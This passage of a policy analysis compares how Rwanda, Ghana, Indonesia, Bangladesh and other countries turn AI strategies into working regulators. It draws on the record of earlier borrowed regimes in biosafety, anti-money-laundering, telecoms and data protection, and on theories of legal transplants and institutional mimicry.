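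The rubric is a poor measure of oversight. Law is one of its twelve criteria, while countries can earn a quarter of the points from summits, partnerships and foreign data centres. Ethiopia shared first place without an AI law, partly because the government had raised its AI Institute's budget by 42%, to about US$7.7 million. That is a substantial budget for an AI body in a poor country, but much of the Institute's work is developing AI products.

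The two surveys differ sharply on Algeria. Shehu and Onunwa gave it 16 points for its AI council, national AI school and investment funds, the same score as Rwanda. The global index gave Algeria 1.2 out of 100 for AI policy and Rwanda 28.5. A government can be serious about building an AI industry while having almost no written policy to protect people from it.

Zambia's strategy runs from 2024 to 2026, so its period is nearly over. Its three phases cover the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. It extends the telecoms regulator's mandate to AI regulation and ethical compliance, which avoids creating a new body. Shehu and Onunwa found about US$335,000 set aside for AI rules, training and awareness, which would pay for little of what a regulator needs.

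An analysis by the Global Center on AI Governance, the organisation behind the index, called Zambia's timetable too ambitious. It also asked how Kenya and Zambia would secure compliance with AI rules when they had not managed it with their data protection laws. The question is worth asking of any country on this list, because for most of them data protection is the closest available test of whether they can enforce AI rules. Data protection laws are older and impose simpler duties, and the same officials will often be in charge of both.

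### Rwanda, Ghana, Indonesia and Bangladesh

Surveys this broad cannot trace an individual commitment from the document to a working office. Chowdhury and Das tried to do this for four countries, using information current to the end of April 2026. Rwanda's situation has changed since then.

| | Rwanda | Ghana | Indonesia | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Policy, April 2023 | Strategy, approved February 2026 | Strategy, 2020 | Policy, early 2026 |
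| Named body with staff and a budget? | New agency with senior staff; budget unclear | Responsible AI Office not open in April 2026 | Ethics council not formed by April 2026 | Seven bodies proposed |
| Can it compel information or tests? | No AI-specific power known | No | No | Proposed |
| Has it used its powers? | No evidence | No body to use them | No body to use them | Too early |
| Did anyone's conduct change? | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Too early |

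Rwanda has the most detailed record. Its government estimated that the 2023 policy would cost US$76.5 million over five years, and by the end of 2023 it had raised US$1.2 million, or less than 2%. By June 2026, total funding for the country's AI hub had reached 25 billion Rwandan francs, very roughly US$17 million. But the hub exists to spread the use of AI, and none of this money is known to have gone to supervision.

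The Responsible AI Office that the policy promised was still closed in April 2026. On 8 June, the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency instead. *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (allAfrica, 2026), republished from Kigali's *New Times*, describes it as the country's first institution dedicated to AI. Its job is to accelerate AI development, adoption, investment and governance. Because the agency will both promote and govern AI, it may have the same conflict of roles as Ethiopia's AI Institute.

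The agency's first appointments fit the same pattern. On 27 October, President Paul Kagame named three senior officials, one each for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships (allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026)). The new chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, had been running the AI hub. None of the three titles includes risk, safety or compliance. The agency is only a few months old, so it deserves some patience, and it could still hire inspectors.

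Moses Mugisha defended this order of events in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (2026). He argued that about 70% of the substance of Rwanda's policy concerns skills, and that the government meant to train people who understand AI before it wrote rules for them to apply. The reasoning is sound, since officials cannot use a rule that demands explanations if they cannot understand the explanations. His argument would be more convincing if the policy had set a date or staffing level at which the rules would begin.

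Skilled people are certainly scarce. In allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. Mabuka found two people, both fully booked for the year. This is one columnist's anecdote, and adapting a model is a different job from auditing one, but a regulator would be hiring from the same tiny pool and competing with better-paid offers.

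Rwanda has carried out other parts of its plans. Internet use rose from 26% of the population in 2020 to 62% in 2024, and schools and hospitals are running AI pilots. Chowdhury and Das also credit the country with protecting its control over its data in practice as well as in speeches.

Ghana's AI strategy covers 2023 to 2033, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026. The strategy includes a timetable and performance indicators, but Shehu and Onunwa found no financing framework and no clear way to report on the indicators. The Responsible AI Office, which was meant to coordinate standards and ethics across sectors, had no funding plan and did not exist two months after the approval.

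UNDP supported Ghana's strategy and ran practical courses to help officials apply it, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026). Ghana therefore fits the global pattern closely. Even without the office, citizens have some protection because Ghana's Data Protection Act covers some uses of AI, but the Act was not written with algorithms in mind.

Indonesia has had the longest time to act. Its 2020 strategy, which covers five sectors up to 2045, called for an AI Ethics Council that still did not exist nearly six years later. In 2024, hackers breached the National Data Centre while the authorities were introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. An ethics council would probably not have prevented the breach, which was a failure of ordinary security, but facial recognition is the sort of project it should have examined beforehand.

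Indonesia is much richer than Rwanda and scored higher on the global index, at 38.8 against 33.6, but it is further from having an AI body. Lack of money may be one reason governments don't keep promises to create one, but this comparison suggests it is not the only reason.

Bangladesh has the most ambitious policy of the four, but also the hardest to judge because it is less than a year old. Besides the seven regulatory bodies, it proposes a national language model. Chowdhury and Das doubt that the state has the staff or the connected systems to carry out these plans. They report that major government databases cannot exchange data and that only 38% of the rural population has internet access. They also expect the new regulators to start with officials on loan from other ministries, as the planned data authority would.

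That last point is a well-informed prediction, based on a decade in the civil service, but nobody has yet had the chance to test it on an AI regulator. Chowdhury and Das would prefer one well-funded body with real authority, working on two or three sectors.

Bangladesh does have one enforceable rule on AI, but it did not come from the new policy. The Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 makes it a crime to create or spread certain harmful content, and it mentions AI by name. Adams and colleagues present it as a good example of a state addressing harm to people as well as technical safety. Police and courts can apply it without an AI laboratory, at least when the content is plainly illegal. However, it does not help someone denied a loan by a biased system.

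Governments also use AI themselves, sometimes in harmful ways. The global index found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways the researchers class as an unacceptable risk, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The list includes Ghana and Bangladesh but not Indonesia, despite the facial recognition that Chowdhury and Das describe there, so it is probably incomplete. A regulator in any of these countries would have to inspect ministries as well as companies, and a body staffed by officials on loan from those ministries is badly placed to do that.

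### Where the decisions happen

All of these measurements start from the document and ask what became of it. UNDP started from the other end, with the AI that public bodies were already using. For UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), its staff held workshops and talks in eleven countries and territories through a programme on AI trust and safety. They found that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen outside policy frameworks, in four places:

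- procurement offices
- contracts with suppliers
- software update cycles
- the informal choices of civil servants who have no clear guidance

Software updates are a less obvious way for AI to enter government without the review that national policy requires. Suppose a welfare ministry buys a program for managing case files. Two years later, the supplier adds a feature that ranks claims by their likelihood of fraud, and caseworkers begin to handle the "low-risk" claims first. Because the ministry has not bought an AI system, nobody carries out the impact assessment that the policy requires for new high-risk systems. No official has broken a rule or decided to adopt AI, and the people whose claims are delayed don't know that a ranking exists.

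A contract can prevent oversight in a similar way. If it gives the ministry no right to see test results or logs, a regulator created three years later may find that the ministry has none to provide.

Eleven places are a small sample, and their governments had joined UNDP's programme, so they may have been more worried about AI than most. The finding is qualitative, with no count of how many decisions took each route. UNDP had drawn much the same conclusion from its own readiness assessments, but that is not independent confirmation. UNDP also offers governments help with these problems.

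The global index also shows that frameworks are least common in the areas where UNDP's staff saw decisions being made. Only 26% of countries have a framework on the public purchase of AI, and only 18% require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest shares among the 17 areas. In Africa, four of 39 countries have a framework on purchasing and none has one on disclosure. The researchers found no African government initiatives in either area.

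A limited choice of suppliers also constrains small countries, because a ministry with one realistic supplier cannot easily insist on better terms. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) drew on 21 digital readiness assessments and found that the obstacles are increasingly institutional as much as technical, including weak coordination, too few specialists and narrow vendor markets.

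In Trinidad and Tobago, UNDP's staff came to see purchasing as a practical way to steer AI when conditions change quickly. In Rwanda, their trust and safety work showed a need for clearer coordination on AI risk and on who takes over when a problem is too serious for the office that found it. Rwanda's policy had already assigned a responsible body to each of 73 activities.

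## What became of earlier rules exported in the same way?

It is too early to judge whether most national AI strategies work. But governments have copied rules from abroad for much longer in other fields, and four of those fields have a useful record: communications, genetically modified organisms, money laundering and data protection.

### Communications laws in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific

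Between 2008 and 2013 the ITU ran three projects on communications law: HIPSSA for sub-Saharan Africa, HIPCAR for the Caribbean and ICB4PAC for the Pacific islands. Bazzanella (2013) traces them to an agreement that the ITU and the European Commission signed at the end of 2007, with money from the European Development Fund. CARICOM and individual Caribbean governments had requested HIPCAR, and African economic communities and regulators' associations had requested HIPSSA. HIPCAR cost US$3 million, and the Commission paid 95% of it, according to the Saint Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Harmonization of ICT policies and legislation across the Caribbean*.

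The method would be familiar to people drafting AI strategies today. ITU's *Support for the Establishment of Harmonized Policies for the ICT Market* describes how participants from each region first agreed on model policies and laws. The ITU then gave individual countries technical help to turn them into national legislation. In the Pacific it also trained officials, because the islands lacked people with the skills for this work (South-South Galaxy's *Capacity-building and ICT Policy, Regulatory and Legislative Frameworks Support*).

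The ITU calls the impact "overwhelmingly positive". Its evidence for the Caribbean is a one-page chart, ITU's *Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013). The chart lists 43 pieces of drafting help, 40 in eight countries and three for ECTEL, the telecoms regulator that five small eastern Caribbean states share. All are marked 100% complete. But the last stage on the chart is adoption by ministers, with no column for a vote in parliament or anything that happened afterwards, so "complete" means that the ITU had finished its part.

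The ITU marked its help with privacy law in Barbados and Jamaica as complete in 2013, but Barbados passed its data protection act in 2019 and Jamaica in 2020. By then the EU had a newer law, the GDPR, which Barbados followed closely.

Telecoms rules had better prospects than privacy rules because most Caribbean countries already had a telecoms law and a regulator when the ITU launched HIPCAR. A telecoms regulator can also charge operators for licences, which gives it an income that doesn't depend on a donor. The model telecoms texts probably fared better for these reasons, but the ITU's own accounts can't confirm this because they don't include a count of laws passed or enforced in any of the three regions.

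### 123 biosafety frameworks

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, is much better documented. It lets a country decide, after assessing the risks, whether to admit genetically modified organisms such as seeds. Few poorer countries had a system for making that decision, so the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, paid the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to help them design one.

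UNEP supplied a guide, a format, a flow chart and a toolkit. Each country appointed a coordinator and a committee, surveyed its existing laws and practices, consulted interested groups and drafted a "national biosafety framework" with five parts: a policy, a set of rules, a procedure for handling applications, a system for monitoring and enforcement, and a way for the public to participate. The project began in 2001 and reached 123 countries, on a total budget of about US$46 million.

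UNEP's evaluation office later hired two consultants to evaluate the project. Risoli and Niggebrügge (2016), in *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"*, report that it originally aimed to get laws, regulations or guidelines in place. Partway through, its managers lowered the goal to a finished draft, which all 123 countries met. In a sample of 37 countries, drafting took a little over three years on average, about twice the planned 18 months.

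The consultants rated 23 of the 37 drafts at least "moderately satisfactory", and a separate review by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found the toolkit broadly consistent with the Protocol. A bad template therefore does not explain why most countries never built a system that mostly worked. The consultants estimated that 25–30% of the countries did so. Another 40–50% got partway, typically with a law and a responsible authority but no detailed regulations or procedures. The remaining 25–30% took no substantial step after the draft.

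The sample countries' own reports to the Protocol's secretariat show where the systems were thin.

| What the country reported having | Countries out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure to monitor or manage modified organisms | 19 |
| A certified laboratory able to detect them | 14 |
| Rules fully in place | 11 |
| An arrangement for funding the system from the budget | 11 |
| Full capacity to enforce the rules on identification and documents | 9 |
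| Adequate institutional capacity to run the system | 6 |

Governments filled in these answers themselves and had little reason to understate their progress. Eight of the countries that claimed to have at least part of a framework had set aside no money to run it.

### Why some biosafety systems worked

Spending more did not buy a better framework. Some countries produced a good one for US$100,000 and others a poor one for US$180,000, and the consultants found no direct link between the two. (Only half of the GEF's money went to the national projects at all. UNEP's management costs alone came to about US$11 million, against a planned US$4 million.)

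Prior experience mattered more. Countries that wrote weak frameworks tended to have little history with biotechnology, few specialists and responsibilities scattered among ministries. A 2005 evaluation for the GEF concluded that the project worked best where some system already existed. Risoli and Niggebrügge only partly agree, because many countries that started from a low base later finished their frameworks, and some made remarkable progress. Bangladesh, Ghana and Indonesia moved towards implementing theirs before UNEP offered a follow-up project, or without one, though some countries in that position had help from other donors. All three have struggled to set up the bodies their AI documents call for, so a government that is slow on AI isn't necessarily slow in other areas.

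The most telling difference between countries was whether their regulators had applications to decide. By early 2016, the countries eligible for GEF money had published 1,426 decisions on modified organisms, and ten of them accounted for 93%. The ten included Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and Vietnam, where companies wanted to sell or grow modified crops. More than a hundred eligible countries had published no decisions. Mongolia's officials had training in risk assessment, but evaluators found that it remained theoretical because they had received no applications. In Mauritius, where the government had approved only some of the regulations, trained people were losing their skills.

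The causation may also run the other way, since companies are more likely to apply where the rules are clear. The count also leaves out decisions that governments never published. Burkina Faso, for example, had posted no approval even though more than 140,000 farmers there were growing genetically modified cotton.

Passing a biosafety law was slow nearly everywhere. It took almost ten years in Laos, Egypt and Kenya, as ministries disagreed and governments changed. Albania and Tanzania gave up on a separate biosafety act. They covered biosafety in their environmental law instead and regulated the release of modified organisms by government decree. The consultants thought this was wise. Small size also caused problems. Bhutan's laboratory needed so little testing material that suppliers didn't bid for the orders.

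Regulators that did have cases relied heavily on the applicant. Every risk assessment that the sample countries published drew on the dossier of the company seeking approval, such as Monsanto, or on earlier assessments from other, mainly rich, countries. Officials in Honduras and Kenya told the consultants that they could not do better themselves. The consultants agreed, but pointed out that a government that doesn't do its own assessment still needs scientists to audit the one it receives.

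Follow-up projects tried to turn the drafts into working systems, and UNEP (2012) evaluated the first fifteen together. Evaluators assessed eleven such projects from 2014 onwards, rating three satisfactory for effectiveness, six moderately satisfactory and two unsatisfactory. These results are decent, and better than the drafting project achieved alone.

Progress has been slow worldwide. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), 55% of the countries compared had fully introduced the measures that the Protocol requires, up eight percentage points from a baseline of about 2011. The figure was 30% in Africa and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nearly all countries in the comparison had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% thought they had enough. The comparison covers only members that had filed both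 reports, just over half of the total, and governments that file on time are probably better organised than the rest. In 2026 a quarter of members missed the reporting deadline, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*.

In December 2022, 22 years after adopting the treaty, the members noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had all the necessary measures in place. They added that fewer countries than before had funding beyond their national budgets (Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Protocol* (2022)). The subject was still on the agenda when negotiators met in August 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026)). IISD, a Canadian research institute, summarised a survey of members in which 39% had never carried out a risk assessment, some because they had never needed to.

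### Money laundering and the two scores

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 39 members are mostly large economies, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. The Recommendations require, among other things, that banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and that a supervisor checks the banks.

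Other governments' experts, or sometimes the IMF or the World Bank, evaluate each country and give it two sets of marks. One is for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and powers that the Recommendations call for. The other is for effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves eleven practical outcomes, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money.

FATF (2022) compiled the results for the 120 jurisdictions evaluated by the end of 2021. Technical compliance was satisfactory in 76% of them, up from 36% in 2012, but supervision was effective in only 10%. Criminals often hide behind anonymous shell companies. Adequate laws on company ownership existed in 52% of countries, but only 9% were applying them with substantial effect. FATF concluded that many countries take a "tick box" approach and neglect results.

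Part of the gap comes from how FATF assembled the numbers. It updated the technical marks whenever a later review credited a country with a new law, but it kept the effectiveness marks from the original evaluation, some of them several years old. A country that had since hired good inspectors got no credit for them. Correcting for this would narrow the gap somewhat but could hardly close most of it.

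Poverty doesn't explain it either. Ten per cent of 120 countries is twelve, and even if all twelve were FATF members, they would be fewer than half of its 37 member states and territories. However, over 80% of members scored well on understanding their own risks, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to a regional body. Large international banks also understood their risks, while small lenders, estate agents, lawyers and accountants mostly did not. So the rules took hold best among firms that could afford a compliance department and had a lot to lose.

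FATF has more leverage than UNEP or the ITU had. It publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with them. That probably explains much of the rise in technical compliance, because passing a law is the quickest way to answer a critical report. The pressure has improved supervision less, and FATF has promised that its next round of evaluations will put more weight on results. The gap between compliance and supervision is visible only because FATF scores them separately. The index by Adams and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for AI, and it counts a workshop as implementing a policy.

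### Data protection and two foreign companies

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018 and quickly became the usual model for privacy law. Nigeria's 2019 regulation copied its definitions and rights, in places almost word for word, according to Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy*. The article groups Kenya, Ghana and South Africa with Nigeria. But Ghana's law dates from 2012 and South Africa's from 2013, so their drafters must have worked from older models, such as the GDPR's European predecessor.

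Nigeria's regulation had some effect. Companies paid more attention to how they handled personal data, and a small industry of compliance consultants grew up. But it left out some of the most useful parts of the law it copied, including strong penalties, a duty to report data breaches, and safeguards for children and for people subject to automated decisions. Nigeria fixed most of these gaps in 2023 with a full statute and a dedicated commission. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises a wider criticism that European-style law assumes an enforcement capacity many adopting countries don't have.

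Two cases show copied law with some force behind it.

In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta US$220 million over WhatsApp's privacy terms, after investigating for about three years with the data protection commission. Meta appealed, and a specialist tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The data protection commission fined Meta a separate US$32.8 million in February 2025, and by October it and Meta were settling out of court.

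Kenya's case concerned Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency worth about US$50 for a scan of their irises. In May 2023 the data protection commissioner told it to stop. It carried on until August, when the interior ministry suspended it after crowds queued in Nairobi to be scanned. In May 2025 the High Court ruled in a civil society group's case that the company had broken data protection law, and ordered it to delete the scans under the commissioner's supervision.

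Registration fees help both data regulators pay staff, but they didn't decide either case. In Nigeria, a competition authority with its own statute and a tribunal to back it imposed the larger fine. In Kenya, the commissioner's instruction had little effect until a ministry that could call on the police stepped in, and a court ordered the deletion at the request of a group outside government. Without such support, a data protection authority could probably have done no more than send a letter. The Republic of Congo has a law but no working authority to send one.

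Market size mattered too. During the dispute, Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, a threat that a government with 200 million citizens can resist more easily than one with two million.

These are the best-known cases, and they reveal little about routine enforcement. They also required no laboratory testing, since investigators could read WhatsApp's terms and anyone in Nairobi could see the queues.

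### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that donors who want supervision have to pay for some of it, then return a few years later to check whether any inspections have taken place. UNEP funded frameworks, and 123 were produced. The ITU counted a draft as complete when its own help ended. FATF offers a good model because it rates countries separately on their laws and on how well those laws work in practice. AI assessments could do the same without waiting for agreement on what a perfect AI law looks like.

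AI regulators also need experience with real cases. Biosafety officials had nothing to do because they received no applications. An AI authority would have plenty to examine, since banks and ministries already use AI, but most laws do not require anyone to apply to it. The Cartagena Protocol requires a country's consent before modified seed can be imported for planting. Without a similar requirement for AI, or a register or complaints office, a new AI authority could be as idle as Mongolia's biosafety officials while use of the systems it should examine spreads.

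Applying older laws may also be quicker than passing new ones. Tanzania used its environmental law for biosafety, and Nigeria imposed its biggest penalty on a technology company largely under consumer and competition law. The AI bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya look weaker by comparison. According to Okolo and Raji, the main Nigerian bill has principles and penalties but no risk levels and few technical requirements, and critics say the Kenyan bill lacks effective enforcement.

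Other parts of the record are a poor guide to AI. A laboratory can test a grain of maize for a known genetic modification and get much the same result in Manila as in Nairobi. No such settled test exists for whether a lending system is unfair or a chatbot is dangerous. Modified maize also changes little after a regulator approves it, so another country's assessment stays useful for years, as it does when medicines regulators rely on one another. An AI supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight, and an assessment of the old version may then be of little use.

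Foreign supply is the hardest difference to judge. Seeds pass through customs, and Worldcoin needed scanning devices and staff in Kenya. Many AI services, however, arrive over the internet from companies with no office in the country, and there is no equivalent of FATF's list to make other firms wary of dealing with them. Meta's case shows that a large market can compel a foreign supplier to answer. In a small market, the only thing a domestic court can enforce may be the contract under which a ministry or local bank buys the system.

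## Why do governments adopt rules that they cannot enforce?

Governments were adopting biosafety and money-laundering rules that they could not enforce long before they wrote AI strategies. Lawyers, sociologists and economists have offered several explanations. Some concern why governments adopt foreign rules, others why those rules have so little effect, and a few why a sensible government might want them anyway.

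### Watson, Legrand and the travelling rule

In *Legal Transplants* (first published in 1974), Watson (1993) finds it paradoxical that countries constantly take laws from one another when many people think of law as the "spirit of the people". He traces legal transplants, or rules moved from one legal system to another, from ancient Near Eastern laws on goring oxen to Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. Authority is central to this history because lawyers borrow from systems they respect and can read about.

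If Watson is right, drafters will copy the most prestigious text within reach, whether or not it suits their country. African technology law fits this pattern well. The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention on cybercrime, data protection and electronic transactions in 2014. According to Yilma and Wodajo, member states avoided ratifying it for ten years and instead wrote national laws inspired by European instruments. Spamann found a similar pattern in how legal texts spread between former colonial powers and countries with the same legal tradition. Most of the people who wrote the treatises and law projects he examined had trained in the country where the tradition began.

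Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de "Transplantes Jurídicos"*, a translation of a 1997 article, denies that legal rules can be transplanted from one country to another. On this view, a rule consists of words and the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on the lawyers' schooling, language and history, which are not transferred with the words, so the receiving country ends up with a different rule. Kazakhstan's "high-risk" category is a partial example. A biased lending system that the EU would classify as high-risk could fall outside the category in Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan's drafters had rewritten the test, so the difference did not come from interpretation alone.

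In a reply in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe*, Watson (2001) suspected that the two were using "transplant" in different senses. Watson accepted that a rule changes when it moves to another country, but argued that countries borrow rules, institutions and concepts, not the "spirit" of a legal system. Even within one country, the same rule works differently for different people. Watson's example is a ban on cocaine, which means one thing to a petty dealer and another to the neighbours.

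Much of the disagreement between the two theories is therefore about the meaning of a word. Their larger weakness, when applied to AI, is that neither predicts that governments will copy the list of banned systems and leave out the inspectors.

### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether the way a country receives foreign law affects how well its legal institutions work. They used 49 non-socialist countries and proceeded in four steps:

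1. They identified ten "origins", such as England, France and the United States, whose legal orders had developed mainly at home. The other 39 countries had received theirs from these ten, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.
2. They split the 39 into receptive and unreceptive transplants. A receptive country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified and 28 did not.
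3. They measured "legality", the effectiveness of legal institutions, by combining five scores for 1980–95. These covered the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts.
4. They estimated how legality varied with the type of reception, the family of law a country belonged to (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD.

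After dropping the variables that made no detectable difference, they arrived at this equation, in which each term counts only if the description fits the country:

legality = constant − 3.0 (unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (French family) + 4.3 (OECD member)

Countries that were unreceptive to transplanted law scored 0.7 of a standard deviation lower on legality, and countries with French law scored about 0.5 lower. Receptive countries scored as well as the countries where the laws originated. In a second equation, legality was associated with higher income, while the type of reception had no separate effect. Multiplying the two estimates implies that income per head in unreceptive countries is a little over a third of what it would otherwise be.

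Evidence from shareholder and creditor law is directly relevant to borrowed AI laws. Countries that borrowed their laws had statutes that protected shareholders and creditors about as well as those in the countries where the laws originated, with no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons. The countries differed in what happened to the law after enactment.

Japan and Colombia illustrate the two kinds of reception. Japan's drafters first worked mainly from French law, then chose German law as the main model for the civil code and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and dropped the requirement that the state approve new companies. It restored the requirement at the end of the century, taking it from Chilean law, after most other countries had relaxed theirs. Legislators who copy the EU AI Act but miss its amendments also risk adopting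 outdated rules.

The estimates deserve some caution because Berkowitz and colleagues classified the countries themselves. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, against 18 of the other 21, so the effect of receptivity is hard to separate from that of OECD membership. In places like Australia, "familiarity" with English law came with mass settlement from Europe, and settlers brought much besides law. The data also concern whole legal systems, and a single AI statute could fare differently.

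For AI, the theory predicts that countries that adapt a template will enforce it better than countries that copy it whole. Tanzania's decision to put biosafety into its existing environmental law is consistent with this. But adaptation can also remove a template's enforcement provisions along with the parts that don't fit, as in Kazakhstan, where drafters adapted the EU's law heavily and ended up with very small fines.

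### Copying for legitimacy

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They called the process isomorphism and described three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as funders or the state. Under mimetic pressure, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that look successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and networks.

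Donor influence, shared consultants and imitation are all visible in AI policy. Germany's development agency counted the uptake of a framework with European premises as a success. Consultants used nearly the same method in Rwanda and Ghana. Serra's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which compares eight jurisdictions, concludes that mimetic pressure led Brazil to model its bill on the EU's law in search of legitimacy, while the country's data protection authority lacks money, autonomy and technical staff. The likely result is what the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling, in which an organisation keeps formal rules for show but works by different ones.

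The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term isomorphic mimicry for states that adopt the outward form of a working institution without its function, and gain legitimacy from the form. They compare this to a harmless snake with the markings of a venomous one. Mimicry can last for decades, because donors who reward the form give officials little reason to develop the function.

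Unlike Watson's theory, mimicry predicts that governments will adopt the cheap, visible parts of a model first and put off the expensive ones. The evidence fits this prediction well. In the global index of Adams and colleagues, training courses were far more common than independent oversight bodies. Several Latin American governments published strategies in English with almost no funding. Yilma and Wodajo suspect that the AU's drafters, under pressure to catch up with Europe, cared more about form than substance.

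The idea that governments adopt such rules only for show fits Brazil less well. A bill meant only for show should have passed easily, but Brazil's AI bill was still pending in May 2026, about a year and a half after the Senate approved it. Legislators and companies don't usually fight that long over rules they expect nobody to enforce.

Mimicry is also hard to disprove, because a government that intends to build a regulator starts the same way as one that doesn't, with a written policy and an unstaffed office. Outsiders can tell them apart only later, by whether the state spends its own money on the office.

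### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) extended the theory to the AI Act two years before it became law, and describes how rules can spread through markets or through legislation.

On the market route, companies carry the rules abroad without any foreign parliament acting. A firm that has built a compliant product for the EU may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to maintain two versions. This is more likely when:

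- the EU market is too big to abandon
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere
- the EU has the expertise to write and enforce them well
- customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price
- separate versions are expensive to develop

Siegmann and Anderljung expected this effect for medical devices and some software that manages workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, whose markets tend to be regional. A state with little regulatory capacity might therefore get safer medical scanners without passing a law, but no help with a lender that rejects applicants from one district.

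The market route cannot explain the AI laws passed so far. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have had no legal reason yet to build compliant versions of those systems.

EU rules can spread through legislation, when foreign governments adopt similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung give four reasons a government might do this: it thinks the EU's text is good, the EU promotes the text in international bodies, companies already comply, or the EU offers something in return. Such an offer worked for privacy. The European Commission can rule that a country's data protection is "adequate", which lets personal data flow there freely from the EU.

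Bhatti (2026) calls this coercion in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes EU-style digital rules. The paper cites a study in which digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries with an EU adequacy ruling. Bhatti counted 16 such rulings in January 2026, and only Argentina's and Uruguay's went to countries in the Global South. Kenya had modelled its law on the EU's, with EU support, but had no ruling.

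The reward is real, but poorer countries seldom get it. The pressure is weaker still for AI, because the AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy ruling. A government trying to please Brussels would also have reason to copy the chapters on supervision carefully, but Kazakhstan left most of them out. Admiration for the text, or convenience, fits the copied AI laws better than trade pressure does.

### When adopting an unenforceable text makes sense

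A rule can be useful to a state that does not intend to enforce it, or does not intend to yet, so adopting one is not necessarily foolish or insincere.

The AU's Continental AI Strategy is the best-documented case. In 2019, African ministers asked for a working group on AI to study, among other things, a common African position. The group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021 and made little progress for some time. Yilma and Wodajo found that most work on the current text took place between April and July 2024, while UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. When the AU's Executive Council endorsed the strategy that July, it also asked governments to have their UN missions argue for the main points of a companion document, the African Digital Compact, and told them to promote the strategy in global talks on AI.

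On this account, the strategy was a bargaining position, so a lack of inspectors is not a failure. The theory predicts a text written for diplomats and timed to the talks, and the dates match. The strategy also urges member states to write their own national strategies, so it was not purely a negotiating paper. As a bargaining tool, it seems to have achieved little. The UN agreement's main results on AI were a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and Yilma and Wodajo see hardly any room in it for a distinctly African position. Much of the strategy already followed concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. Its drafters had attended a dialogue with the OECD in March 2024, shortly before the rush began.

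The explanation doesn't stretch to most national strategies. Rwanda's is a detailed work plan, which diplomats in New York had no use for.

A national document may instead be a signal to investors that the country is open to AI business and that its policy will be predictable. That would explain why most of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read aim for AI leadership, and why Kazakhstan's penalties are so light. But a government can easily publish a strategy without a budget, so investors can learn little from it about what the government will do. If the estimates by Berkowitz and colleagues are a guide, investors should care more about courts and contracts than about the document's text. Bhatti goes further and argues that EU-style rules drive investment away.

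The most hopeful explanation is that governments adopt strategies as a first step towards law. Ethiopia presents its AI policy as a "foundational document" for later legislation, and the country's AI Institute had a draft law by 2025. The EU took six years to go from its 2018 strategy to the AI Act. Most African strategies date from 2023 or later, so it is too early to judge them. But Mauritius had announced no AI bill by 2025, seven years after its strategy, while Morocco had proposed AI bills without writing a strategy first. In the UN's biosafety project, some countries passed laws and others stopped at the draft, and the same will probably happen with today's AI strategies.

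### Three explanations of the gap

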